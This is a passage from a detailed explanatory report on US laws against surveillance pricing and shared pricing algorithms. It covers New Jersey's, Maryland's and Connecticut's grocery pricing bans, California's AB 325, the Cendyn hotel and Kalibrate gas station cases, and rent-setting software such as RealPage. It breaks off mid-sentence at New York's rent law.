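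The ban also covers more methods of pricing than the other two. A seller may not use surveillance pricing "or any other pricing strategy" that varies the price of these goods based on personal data, including data that software has inferred. The ban applies even if the seller doesn't use an algorithm. Read literally, it covers a butcher who takes a dollar off for a customer he knows has been ill, unless an exception applies. It would probably also cover a random price test that assigned prices by account number.

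Unlike Maryland's and Connecticut's bans, New Jersey's applies to lower prices too, so sellers need an exception for every personal discount. The act has three:

- A seller may charge different consumers different prices to reflect the reasonable cost of serving them, but may not change such a price more than once in 24 hours.
- It may offer a discount to a broad group, such as teachers or veterans, if it discloses the conditions publicly and applies them uniformly.
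- It may offer discounts through a loyalty program that shoppers choose to join, including coupons for individual members based on their purchases.

The loyalty program must publish uniform terms and explain its discounts and data practices to members. A seller that uses personal data for any of the permitted price differences may not use that data for another purpose without the consumer's consent.

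Each discount must be a reduction from a price the seller has recently and regularly offered to the public for that product. A supermarket that normally sells cereal for $5 could not list it at $7 for a day to advertise a $5 "member price". This requirement also closes the gap in Maryland's loyalty exception, because a program that quoted a regular customer $6 for $5 cereal would not be giving her a discount.

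New Jersey lawmakers helped shoppers by deleting a clause that would have let sellers use a consumer's location to assess local supply and demand. New York's state and city bills allow this use.

A violation counts as an unlawful practice under New Jersey's Consumer Fraud Act, so the attorney general can sue. Skadden notes that individuals can sue too, including in class actions. Fines under the act are up to $10,000 for a first offense and $20,000 for later ones, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026). The attorney general can also recover shoppers' actual losses from a seller that was at least negligent. An earlier draft set a minimum of $50,000 for each violation, but lawmakers removed that minimum in June.

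The act also stops stores from introducing digital shelf labels for a year, starting on February 1, 2027. Stores that already use them may repair or replace them. During that year, the New Jersey Innovation Authority, a state agency, must study the labels' effects, including whether they make personalized pricing easier.

### Seattle

Seattle acted before New York City, with a grocery pricing ordinance that Mayor Katie Wilson championed. The version proposed in August 2026 barred grocers from using personal data to set different prices for individual shoppers, in stores and online, according to GeekWire's *Seattle weighs ban on surveillance pricing at grocery stores*. Sundberg reported in *Seattle Advances Ban on Surveillance Pricing, Targeting Grocery Giants* (2026) that Wilson aimed it at large grocery companies. Shaunie Wheeler of MLK Labor, a local union federation, said in a statement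 from the Seattle Mayor's Office that stores should not be able to use such data to "create fake discounts".

### California's inquiry and its failed bill

California has no ban on personalized pricing, but its attorney general, Rob Bonta, is examining the practice under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which generally limits companies to using personal data in ways that customers would reasonably expect. In January 2026 he wrote to companies, including retailers, grocers and hotels, to ask how they use customers' data to set prices.

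A privacy law regulates how companies use data, not whether they charge people different prices. Suppose a supermarket asks for a customer's address to deliver her groceries, then charges her more because she lives in an expensive neighborhood. Bonta could argue that she expected the store to use her address only for delivery. The supermarket would have a stronger defense if it had told her clearly that her address might affect her prices. The law therefore gives companies a reason to disclose personalized pricing, as New York's Disclosure Act does, but it doesn't clearly prohibit it. California's separate law on shared pricing software doesn't help this customer either, because only one store set her price.

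Assembly Bill 2564 would have gone further. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 2564* (2026) summarized the April version as a "blanket ban" on retailers' use of personally identifying information to charge people different prices. Retailers could still charge a customer more if the whole difference came from the cost of serving that customer, and they could still offer a discount with publicly disclosed conditions to everyone who met them. Only public prosecutors could have sought penalties, but consumers could have asked a court to stop a violation, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2564* (2026).

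California's Assembly passed AB 2564 on May 27 by 42 votes to 21. The Senate amended the bill and approved it by 22 to 14 on August 31, the last day of the state's two-year session, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2564* (2026). Because of the amendments, the Assembly had to vote again before the bill could go to Governor Gavin Newsom. The Assembly failed to hold that vote by midnight, according to Gizmodo's *California’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom’s Desk*, and the bill died with the session. It never reached Newsom, although KALW's *California lawmakers have passed a bill to ban surveillance pricing* (2026) reported that it had. Supporters will have to introduce a new bill in 2027.

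Retailers had argued that the bill would restrict personalized discounts. Supporters replied that stores could still offer them if they explained who qualified. One person KALW interviewed thought a parent might shop elsewhere after learning that she was getting 5 percent off because the store knew she needed diapers. That is plausible, but it partly supports the retailers' complaint, because a store may stop offering a discount if the reason for it is embarrassing to explain. After the bill failed, the California Retailers Association told Gizmodo that it hoped next year's discussions could begin with points the two sides agree on.

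### The statutes compared

| Law | Scope | Main exceptions | Enforcer | Penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Higher prices for untaxed food at large stores and delivery services | Promotions, loyalty prices, subscriptions, consent, costs, local demand | Attorney general, after 45 days to correct | Up to $10,000 per violation, $25,000 for repeats | October 1, 2026 |
| Connecticut | Higher prices at retailers and delivery services; notice for other sellers | Ordinary promotions, loyalty programs, digital coupons | Attorney general | Remedies under the state's unfair trade law | July 1, 2027 |
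| New Jersey | Higher or lower prices for groceries and household goods from any seller | Cost differences, public group discounts, voluntary loyalty programs | Attorney general and shoppers | Up to $10,000, then $20,000, plus damages | August 1, 2027 |
| California's AB 2564 | Higher or lower prices for retail goods | Cost differences, discounts with public conditions | Public prosecutors; shoppers for court orders only | Civil penalties | Never enacted |

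The three enacted laws cover different products. If a large supermarket charges a customer extra because its software predicts the customer will pay it, all three laws prohibit the surcharge on cereal, though Maryland's has exceptions. Maryland's law doesn't prohibit it on shampoo, and only Connecticut's prohibits it on jeans. None of the three appears to be aimed at hotel rooms or airline tickets. New York's One Fair Price Act would cover services as well as goods, so if Hochul signed it, it would be considerably broader than any of them.

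### A lower price for a shopper who has stopped buying

A grocery app sells a box of cereal for $5. One customer used to buy it every week but hasn't ordered anything for two months, so the app's software offers her the same box for $4. Another customer still buys it every week and pays $5.

Maryland allows this. Its law prohibits only higher prices, and the weekly customer is paying the app's normal price of $5. Even if she argued that $5 is a higher price than $4, the app could rely on the exception for temporary discounts meant to keep existing customers.

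The offer should also be lawful in Connecticut, where digital coupons remain legal. The app would not have to tell either customer why their prices differ. In New York, the Disclosure Act already requires the notice beside the $4 price.

**New Jersey is the hardest case.** The app has used a customer's purchase history to vary the price, which is unlawful unless an exception applies. The loyalty program exception is the safest. If the customer chose to join and the program's terms say that members who haven't ordered for 60 days may get a coupon, the offer looks like a purchase-based coupon that the act permits. The offer would be harder to defend if the software picked her because her browsing suggested that she had found a cheaper store, since browsing isn't a purchase.

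Without a loyalty program, the app could try to use the exception for group discounts. It would have to publish the 60-day condition and give the $4 price to everyone who met it. The act lists teachers and veterans as examples of a broad group but doesn't limit the exception to groups like those. People who haven't ordered for 60 days might qualify, but a seller couldn't be sure until a court or regulator said so.

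Seattle's proposal covered any price that differs between individual shoppers because of their data, so a large grocer there would also need an exception for the $4 offer. No California statute specifically prohibits the offer. The state's privacy law might if customers would not expect the app to use their order history this way, but many people probably do expect a store to send offers based on past orders. AB 2564 would have allowed the discount on the same basis as New Jersey's group exception, if the store published the condition and charged everyone who met it the same price.

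Now suppose the app leaves the first customer's price at $5 and charges the weekly customer $6. New Jersey's law prohibits this, and so does Connecticut's if the app belongs to a retailer or delivery service. Maryland's does too, unless the $6 price falls under one of the law's exceptions for loyalty programs, subscriptions or consent.

The app could get the same result by raising its public price to $6 and sending $5 coupons to everyone except the weekly customer. New Jersey's definition of a discount requires the public price to be genuine, so this would be risky there. Maryland's act doesn't specify what a "higher price" must be higher than, so the app would have a good chance of defending the coupons as a promotion.

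### Is the problem real, and who should be able to sue?

Some critics think even Maryland's narrow law is unnecessary. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), they call it a "cure in search of a disease", arguing that nobody has observed the harm it addresses in markets as competitive as groceries. They also say it is already illegal to use pricing to exclude competitors or exploit a dominant position.

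The first point has some merit. The Instacart study found different prices for identical groceries, but it didn't establish that personal data caused them, and Maryland's official analysis of the bill relied on the FTC staff's findings about what pricing tools can do. The point about existing law is much weaker. A supermarket with several rivals can charge one customer an extra dollar for cereal without excluding a competitor or dominating a market, so antitrust law would rarely help that customer. If competition does keep personal surcharges out of grocery stores, Maryland's ban will cost those stores little, since it doesn't restrict their discounts.

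New Jersey Globe's *Sherrill signs law banning ‘surveillance pricing’ on groceries* (2026) reported that business groups warned the New Jersey law could jeopardize discounts and loyalty programs. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the bill "flawed" for the same reason, according to Grocery Dive. Governor Sherrill's office replied in a statement published by the State of New Jersey that the act does not ban loyalty programs or discounts.

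A late amendment supports the governor's side. In May a committee added a condition that every loyalty member receive "uniform" benefits, which would have made it hard to send one member a coupon for coffee and another a coupon for tea. In June lawmakers changed the condition to require that benefits be offered under uniform terms and conditions. A store can now give the two members different coupons if it applies the same rules to both.

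The businesses' concern is more convincing when it comes to mistakes. A supermarket's coupons are exempt only while its loyalty program meets every condition in the act. If the store failed to explain one of its data practices, customers could bring a class action arguing that all its personalized coupons had been unlawful. They might struggle to show that a discount had cost them anything, but the expense of defending such a case could lead a cautious store to send everyone the same coupon.

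Maryland and Connecticut avoided that risk by leaving enforcement to the attorney general, but shoppers there depend on one office to find violations that are almost impossible to see from outside the business. Under New Jersey's law, a customer who discovers that she paid more than her neighbor can sue.

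## California's law on pricing software shared by competitors

California's Assembly Bill 325 (AB 325), in force since January 1, 2026, covers competitors that set prices with the same software. Unlike the laws described so far, which concern one seller's use of shoppers' data, it can apply even when every shopper sees the same price. It amends the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law, passed in 1907. Senate Bill 763 (SB 763), which took effect the same day, raised the act's penalties.

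### Two gas stations

Suppose two gas stations face each other across an intersection. Each pays $4.00 a gallon for gas, and together they sell 10,000 gallons a day whether the price is $4.30 or $4.40. Each sells half if they charge the same price, but if one charges 10 cents less, it sells 8,000 gallons and the other sells 2,000.

| Station A's price | Station B's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
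|---|---|---|---|
| $4.30 | $4.30 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| $4.40 | $4.40 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $4.30 | $4.40 | $2,400 | $800 |

Both stations earn more when both charge $4.40, but either can then make an extra $400 a day by undercutting the other. A station that raises its price from $4.30 to $4.40 alone loses $700 a day until the other follows. Competition therefore tends to keep the price at $4.30, which saves drivers $1,000 a day in total.

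Now suppose both stations subscribe to the same pricing service. Each sends it sales and cost data, and the service recommends a price of $4.40 to both. The owners have never spoken. But each knows that the other subscribes and that subscribers usually accept the recommendations, so raising the price seems much less risky.

The software can also make the higher price last. If A cuts its price to $4.30 and B takes five days to match it, A gains $400 on each of those days. For the last two days of the week, A earns $500 a day less than it would have at $4.40, so it finishes the week $1,000 ahead. If the software detects the cut and B matches it after one day, A gains $400 once and then loses $500 a day for six days, finishing $2,600 behind. With these numbers, a price cut pays off within the week only if B takes at least four days to respond.

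The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the final analysis of AB 325 before it passed, also describes how shared software can follow competitors' prices and punish a seller that departs from the pattern, without human intervention. The software works best this way when most nearby sellers subscribe, because a third station that set its own price at $4.30 would take customers from the other two.

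Fast software can have this effect even if the stations don't share it. If each station's own program matched the other's price within an hour, neither station would gain much by cutting its price. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, notes that scholars have worried since the 2010s that separate pricing programs could learn to collude. AB 325 doesn't address that problem.

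### The missing agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, prohibits contracts and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade, and the Cartwright Act is similar. If the two owners meet and agree to charge $4.40, they break both laws, whether or not the price is fair. If B's owner simply sees A's sign and decides to match it, neither has done anything illegal, though drivers pay just as much.

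Shared software is hard to classify because each seller deals only with the software company. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the FTC, suggested in 2017 replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob isn't allowed to collect confidential pricing plans from every seller in a market and then tell them all what to charge, software probably isn't either.

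Lawyers call Bob's arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. Bob is the hub, his dealings with each seller are the spokes, and an agreement among the sellers is the rim. The rim is the hardest part to prove, since each seller can claim it just bought a useful product.

Plaintiffs face this problem at the start of a case. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that a complaint must contain facts suggesting an agreement, and that prices moving in parallel are not enough if independent decisions could explain them just as well. A plaintiff who can't meet this standard never sees the companies' internal documents, where any evidence of an agreement is likely to be.

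### Two rulings on the same hotel software

*Gibson v. Cendyn* was the first federal appeals ruling on shared pricing software. Visitors to Las Vegas sued Cendyn, which licensed pricing software called GuestRev, and several hotel owners on the Strip that licensed it, including Caesars and Wynn. According to the Ninth Circuit's August 2025 opinion (FindLaw, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*), hotels continuously sent GuestRev their prices and occupancy, and it recommended room rates at least once a day. Hotels could reject the recommendations, but Cendyn claimed in its marketing that they accepted 90 percent of them.

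The visitors alleged that the hotels had agreed with each other to follow the software. The trial court found too few facts to support that claim, and the visitors abandoned it on appeal. The hotels had adopted the software over about a decade, starting with Caesars in 2004, which looks more like separate decisions than a joint one.

That left the claim that the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn had together raised prices. The Ninth Circuit rejected it because buying software doesn't stop a hotel from competing. The court compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels their guests like to sleep late. The hotels may all start charging for late checkout, but each still wants to win guests from the others. The comparison works less well for advice about prices, because a hotel that knows its competitors usually accept the same software's rates has some idea of what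 they will charge.

The court wrote that its analysis might have been different if the visitors had alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. It also left open whether a hotel may give an outside company binding control over its prices. The Justice Department had urged a broader approach, under which signing up with a common software provider after an invitation to act together can itself show an agreement, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reported in April that the Supreme Court had declined to take the visitors' case.

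On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and neighboring states, revived a similar case against Atlantic City casino hotels that used the same Cendyn software. These plaintiffs had kept their hub-and-spoke claim. They alleged that the software combined the hotels' nonpublic data and that room rates rose by $15 to $60 while occupancy fell, according to *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* (2026), by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

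The falling occupancy mattered because guests at a casino hotel also gamble. A hotel with empty rooms would normally cut its rates to attract guests, unless it expected its competitors to keep theirs high. The Third Circuit also held that the hotels' power to override the software didn't defeat the claim. The court didn't expect the plaintiffs to explain how Cendyn's proprietary software worked before they had access to any evidence about it.

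*Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) describes the two rulings as arguably in conflict. The conflict is narrower than the opposite results suggest, because the Ninth Circuit never ruled on the claim that the Third Circuit allowed to proceed. A plaintiff who can show only that competitors bought the same pricing software and that prices then rose still has a weak federal case.

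### What AB 325 prohibits

Governor Newsom signed AB 325 (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 325*, 2025) on October 6, 2025. The law defines a common pricing algorithm as "any methodology" that two or more persons use and that "uses competitor data" to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price or commercial term. The methodology need not involve AI or even a computer, so a consultant's spreadsheet could qualify.

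Commercial terms include availability, level of service and output. If shared software recommended that two hotels keep a tenth of their rooms off the market, it could be a common pricing algorithm even if it never recommended a rate. Prices include pay for employees and independent contractors, so the law can also apply to two delivery companies that use the same software to decide what to pay drivers.

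The law prohibits using such an algorithm in only two situations, and both prohibitions apply to software companies as well as their customers.

The first prohibition covers using or distributing the algorithm as part of a contract, trust or conspiracy to restrain trade in violation of the Cartwright Act. This adds little, because such conspiracies were already illegal. *AB 325 and SB 763*, an article by lawyers in the Daily Journal, summarized the bill as "same prohibited conduct, new lower pleading standard".

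The law's second prohibition is on coercion. Nobody may use or distribute a common pricing algorithm and coerce another person to adopt the price or commercial term it recommends for the same or similar products in California. The plaintiff doesn't need to prove an agreement between competitors. For example, if a pricing service charged station A a penalty every time its price fell below the recommendation, A's relationship with station B wouldn't matter.

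AB 325 doesn't define coercion. The Senate Judiciary Committee understood it as imposing negative consequences on someone who doesn't accept a price. Its examples included financial penalties, withholding a financial benefit, hiding a seller's listings and adjusting the algorithm to hurt the seller. On that reading, a travel site that moved a hotel to the tenth page of search results for rejecting its recommended rate would break the law. A service that applied its recommendations automatically probably wouldn't break it if the hotel could turn that setting off without losing anything.

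Discounts are harder to judge. A software company that charges $500 a month, or $300 for clients who accept at least 90 percent of its recommendations, could describe the difference as a reward. The committee's reference to withholding a financial benefit suggests a court might call it coercion, but the committee's views don't bind courts.

An earlier draft, which the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analyzed, would also have covered a business that should have known its software was part of a price-fixing scheme. Lawmakers dropped that rule, so under the final text a station owner who carelessly subscribes to such a service is not liable without an agreement or coercion.

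### A lower bar for complaints

AB 325's other main change is to what a plaintiff must allege in a complaint. The plaintiff needs to allege only facts that make a conspiracy plausible, not facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action".

Suppose a driver alleges that the two gas stations subscribed to the same service, accepted 90 percent of its recommendations and raised their prices together. A federal judge applying *Twombly* might dismiss the case because the two owners could have chosen a popular product independently. Under AB 325, a judge can't dismiss it just because the driver hasn't ruled out independent choice. The judge must still find a conspiracy plausible, and the law doesn't specify how much evidence beyond parallel prices that requires.

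The change may be smaller than supporters expected. The California Senate Judiciary Committee said that federal law requires plaintiffs to have facts pointing toward an agreement, which is more accurate than the Assembly's description that they must rule out independent conduct. The Atlantic City plaintiffs met the federal standard without direct proof that the hotels had conspired.

The new rule covers every conspiracy claim under the Cartwright Act, including those that involve no software, according to Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026). The firm adds that federal courts may not apply the rule. They often decide cases under state law but generally follow their own procedural rules, and a judge could treat what a complaint must contain as procedural. A lawsuit that would survive in a California state court might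 then fail in federal court.

Once a case gets past this stage, the plaintiff still has to prove the conspiracy.

### Penalties under SB 763

| | Before 2026 | Since January 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum criminal fine for a company | $1 million | $6 million |
| Maximum criminal fine for an individual | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Imprisonment | Up to three years | Up to three years |
| Separate civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million |
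| Damages for people harmed | Three times their loss | Three times their loss |

Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Approves Higher Penalties Under California Antitrust Law* (2025) reports that Attorney General Bonta supported the increases because he considered the old penalties too low to deter companies. Courts could already exceed the old $1 million limit by imposing a fine of twice the gain or loss from a violation, if that was higher. A scheme that earned $50 million could have led to a $100 million fine.

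The civil penalty is in addition to criminal fines and damages, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *California Strengthens Its Antitrust Law with Stiffer Penalties* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *California Increases Antitrust Penalties* (2025) adds that the attorney general's antitrust division can now spend the fines it recovers on enforcement, but says that courts may not impose the new maximums.

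For many companies, private lawsuits will be the greater risk. A driver who overpays by 10 cents a gallon on 500 gallons a year loses $50 and can claim $150, which isn't worth a lawsuit. A class action for a million such drivers could seek $150 million. The Cartwright Act also lets people sue if they bought through an intermediary instead of directly from a company in the conspiracy.

### What sellers may still do

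Dynamic pricing remains lawful, and a business can still use its own pricing algorithm, including one that reads competitors' public prices. *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, also concludes that AB 325 does not affect proprietary tools.

| What the two gas stations do | Under AB 325 |
|---|---|
| Each uses its own program to match the other's posted price | Lawful |
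| Each independently subscribes to the same service and is free to ignore it | Lawful |
| They agree to charge what the service recommends | Unlawful, as before |
| The service penalizes a station for charging less than it recommends | Unlawful, even if the stations have no agreement |

In the second case, the stations' conduct is lawful but may still look suspicious enough to bring a lawsuit.

AB 325 applies whether or not the software uses shoppers' personal data. It doesn't require a notice, so drivers may not know that the stations share software. A separate 2025 proposal, SB 295, would have required businesses that use pricing algorithms to make certain disclosures.

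The same product can raise questions about both personalized pricing and price-fixing. The Ninth Circuit's opinion describes GuestRev as providing "personalized pricing for every guest". If two New York hotels used such a product with guests' personal data, each would have to give the notice the Disclosure Act requires, whether or not they had fixed prices.

### Objections from business groups

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition against AB 325 that included retailers, hotels, restaurants and fuel sellers. It argued that price-fixing was already illegal, with or without software. Bonta's office agreed but supported the bill because it made this explicit. The objection is fair for the ban on conspiracies, but it doesn't apply to the coercion rule or the new pleading standard.

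The coalition also told the Senate Judiciary Committee that coercion "is not an antitrust concept" and that it knew of no software company accused of forcing anyone to accept a price. The committee's analysis cites a 1982 California decision, *Kolling v. Dow Jones*, which held that a supplier's coercion of its distributors could establish an antitrust violation. Coercion was therefore already a concept in California antitrust law, although that case concerned a supplier and the businesses that resold its product. Lawmakers addressed another of the coalition's complaints by linking the coercion to a price that the common algorithm recommends.

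*California Legislature Passes AB 325* (2025), a press release from the office of Assemblymember Aguiar-Curry, who wrote the bill, described more protection for businesses than the law provides. It stated that the amendments limited liability to cases in which a business "is forced to follow a common pricing algorithm". That limit applies only to the coercion rule, and competitors that willingly agree to follow an algorithm are also liable. The press release also mentioned a safe harbor for small businesses that use these tools unknowingly, but the law exempts consumers and has no separate exemption for small businesses. They have to rely on having joined no conspiracy and coerced nobody.

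The coalition also feared that a business could face legal trouble for using prices that anyone can look up. The law does cover public data because, according to the California Assembly, software that processes the same public prices in the same way for several competitors can help them collude. In the gas station example, B's software can respond to a price cut by A using only A's posted price. Using public data isn't illegal in itself, though, because a plaintiff must still show a conspiracy or coercion.

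The coalition also warned that the law would discourage tools that save money and help prices follow supply and demand. It thought small businesses would suffer most because they rely on bought software to compete with companies that have far more data. This is its strongest objection. A national chain can build its own algorithm and avoid the rules on shared ones, while a family-owned motel has to buy the product its competitors buy. The motel would probably win a lawsuit over that alone, but it might first have to pay lawyers through a long exchange of documents. Its safest choice might be to give up the software, even if it had used it mainly to fill empty rooms at lower rates.

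### The gas station lawsuit

On June 22, 2026, three California drivers filed one of the first lawsuits to rely on AB 325. The main defendant is Kalibrate, a fuel-pricing software company. The others include Marathon, BP, 7-Eleven, Circle K, Walmart and Albertsons, which together run more than 1,700 gas stations in the state (Stempel, *BP, Marathon, 7-Eleven, Walmart sued for allegedly using AI*, Reuters).

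In *Joel Casciani, Paola Hartman, and Crystal Turnbough vs. Knowledge Support Systems, Inc*, the drivers' lawyers, led by Economides, allege that stations give Kalibrate confidential cost and volume data and let it set their prices. They also describe a feature for launching "restorations", in which nearly all the stations in an area raise their prices sharply at about the same time. If the allegation is accurate, the feature solves the problem of being the first to raise prices, which cost a station $700 a day in the earlier example.

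Some of the other evidence is weaker. Popular Information's *Gas stations are using AI to inflate prices, new lawsuit alleges* reports that Kalibrate advertised that one station's sales volume fell by 2.2 percent while its profit rose by $587 a week. A station could get that result without coordinating with competitors if its old price had been too low. The newsletter also reports the more serious allegation that Kalibrate showed potential customers their competitors' confidential sales volumes. The Las Vegas visitors had no comparable claim about confidential data.

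*Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says* (Rico, 2026) reports that the complaint cites research that found such software raised prices by about 6 cents a gallon on average, and by up to 30 cents where many stations use it. PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) reports alleged increases of up to 22 cents for gasoline and 33 cents for diesel. The drivers also say that each extra cent costs Californians $134 million a year. That figure covers statewide fuel sales, so multiplying it by 6 or 30 would greatly overstate what customers of these stations lost.

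Kalibrate's website describes each retailer's AI as "completely separate, with no shared data or models", according to *Lawsuit claims AI was used to manipulate prices*, an article on the minor news site TopGir. If that is true, Kalibrate could argue that it sells many separate algorithms instead of a common one. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that the bill covers a single algorithm that advises several businesses and does not affect separate products that happen to use the same data. The drivers could reply that the enacted definition covers any "methodology", and that separate copies of one program use the same method. Walmart said it was reviewing the complaint and would respond in court, while BP declined to comment, according to Transport Topics' *Lawsuit Says Gas Stations Used AI to Set California Prices*.

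The suit relies only on the Cartwright Act and cites AB 325's ban on conspiracies, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *California's New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026). The complaint also alleges that several fuel brands control whether their franchisees adopt Kalibrate. That could support a coercion claim if a brand punished a franchisee for charging less than the software recommended, but a brand can require a station to install the software without requiring it to accept the recommended price.

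The drivers want to represent everyone who has bought gas at these stations since June 2022. For purchases before 2026, they will have to show that the older parts of the Cartwright Act already prohibited the conduct, so they describe AB 325 as confirming what the law had always meant. They sued in federal court in Sacramento, so the judge may have to decide whether the lower pleading standard applies there.

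*Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), a letter from the state's Division of Petroleum Market Oversight, told gasoline sellers about the new law six weeks before it took effect. In May 2026 the division subpoenaed some station owners over high prices, though it has not publicly connected those subpoenas to Kalibrate. No ruling in the drivers' case is known as of early December 2026.

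## Rent-setting software in Connecticut and New York

In late 2025, Connecticut and New York each passed a law on software that landlords use to set rents. The best-known supplier is RealPage, a Texas company that federal and state authorities have accused of helping landlords raise rents together. New York's law is stricter than California's AB 325 because a landlord can break it without agreeing to anything with another landlord. On September 29, 2026, a federal judge blocked that part of the law on free-speech grounds.

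### What RealPage's software does

A landlord with 300 apartments has to set a rent whenever an apartment falls vacant or a lease is about to end. A landlord that uses RealPage's software gives the company records of its leases, rents and vacancies. The software forecasts demand and recommends a rent for each apartment, which a manager can accept or override.

The software also advises on how full a building should be. If a landlord rents 291 of a building's 300 apartments at $2,000 a month, the building brings in $582,000. At $2,100, with only 282 rented, it brings in $592,200, so the landlord earns more with nine extra apartments empty. A landlord could work this out alone, and hotels and airlines have long used similar methods.

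In August 2024, the Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in federal court in North Carolina. They alleged that competing landlords sent RealPage confidential data on rents and leases, and that its software used the combined data to advise each landlord, making it less risky for any one of them to raise rents. The Justice Department (2025) also accused RealPage of monopolizing the market for this software. It said rival products could not compete on their merits unless their makers signed similar data agreements with landlords.

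Arizona sued separately and estimated that landlords follow RealPage's recommendations more than 90 percent of the time, according to Open Markets Institute's *RealPage Claims Berkeley Ban on Algorithmic Rent-Setting Violated Its Free Speech*. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove much by itself, since landlords may follow the advice simply because it is profitable. Arizona's more serious allegations are that RealPage encouraged landlords to accept recommendations automatically, assigned "pricing advisors" to make sure they complied, and threatened to remove those who deviated too often. Such pressure would help a group of landlords keep prices up, but a landlord acting alone would have no reason to want it.

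### The effect on rents

Researchers have to estimate what rents would have been without the software. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim matched apartment rents from 2005 to 2019 with records of which management companies had adopted pricing software. In buildings with the software, rents rose more in booms and fell more in slumps than in other buildings nearby. A good forecasting tool could produce that pattern without any coordination among landlords.

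The economists then modeled how tenants choose between apartments and tested two explanations of the observed rents. In one, each landlord maximizes its own profit. In the other, landlords that use the software set rents as if they shared their profits. The second explanation fit the data better, and it implied that coordination raised rents by an average of about $25 a month in about 4.2 million apartments, or roughly $1.3 billion a year in total.

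In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers published a higher estimate of $70 a month for each apartment priced with the software, or $3.8 billion in 2023. It also used a model to calculate how much more landlords would charge if they coordinated than if they competed. The $25 estimate is better supported, because Calder-Wang and Kim tested whether coordination explained actual rents before they calculated its cost. But their data end in 2019, and the software may have had a larger effect since then.

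### The November 2025 settlement

On November 24, 2025, the Justice Department and RealPage filed a proposed settlement. RealPage would pay no fine and could go on selling its software, but the judgment proposed by the Justice Department would change how the software works:

- When it recommends a rent, the software may not use competitors' confidential data.
- RealPage may train its models on confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and may not use them to estimate differences between areas smaller than a state.
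- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases or aligned the rents of competing landlords.
- It must stop surveying landlords for confidential market information, and may not discuss trends drawn from such data at its meetings about the software.

RealPage also agreed to a court-approved monitor and a written antitrust compliance policy, and the settlement is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the law firm Patterson Belknap.

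The data rules address the central allegation. In December 2026, for instance, the software could have learned from a competitor's lease signed in summer 2025, but not from one signed in summer 2026. It could still draw on the rents that competitors advertise, so if several landlords on one street use RealPage, the same program can respond to all their public prices.

RealPage's other cases continued after the settlement. In North Carolina, the company argued that the settlement made the states' claims moot, and the states asked the court to reject that argument (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In a separate group of private lawsuits, a Tennessee judge refused to let state attorneys general join settlement talks but promised to consider their objections to any deal (Law360, *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*).

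Landlords also face lawsuits under city laws. Philadelphia and Minneapolis are among the cities that restrict rent-setting software, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) describes a new wave of these cases and says that liability may be simpler to prove under the local rules than under antitrust law, and that penalties could be significant.

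### Connecticut's restriction

Connecticut's rule is Section 32 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Housing Growth* (2025), which legislators passed as House Bill 8002 in a special session in November 2025. The section makes it a violation of the state's antitrust act to use a "revenue management device" to set rents or occupancy levels for homes, according to an official analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2025). It appears to have applied since January 1, 2026.

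The rule covers occupancy as well as rent, so a landlord can't avoid it by setting its own rents and letting the software decide how many apartments to leave empty. House Bill 5002, which Governor Lamont vetoed earlier in 2025, contained the same restriction (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2025).

The law's scope depends on what counts as a revenue management device. House Bill 7209, an earlier proposal from the Connecticut General Assembly (2025), defined an "algorithmic device" as software that performs calculations on "nonpublic competitor data" about rents or occupancy to advise a landlord what rent to charge or whether to leave a unit vacant. The enacted law also appears to cover only software that uses nonpublic data. If so, a landlord in Hartford may use a program that reads competitors' advertised rents, but not one that draws on their signed leases.

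Advertised and signed rents can differ greatly. Suppose a landlord advertises apartments at $2,200 a month but gives new tenants a free month, so they pay an average of about $2,017 a month over the year. The advertisement may show only the $2,200. A competitor that knows the lower figure can tell how much the landlord will discount to fill apartments, which competing landlords would normally keep private.

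### New York's "coordinating function"

Governor Hochul signed New York's law on October 16, 2025, and it took effect on December 15. New York was the first state to ban the use of pricing algorithms to set residential rents, according to Multifamily Dive. The law added section 340-b to the General Business Law. Its text, in Senate Bill 7882 from the New York State Senate, depends on the term "coordinating function". Software performs this function if it does all of the following:

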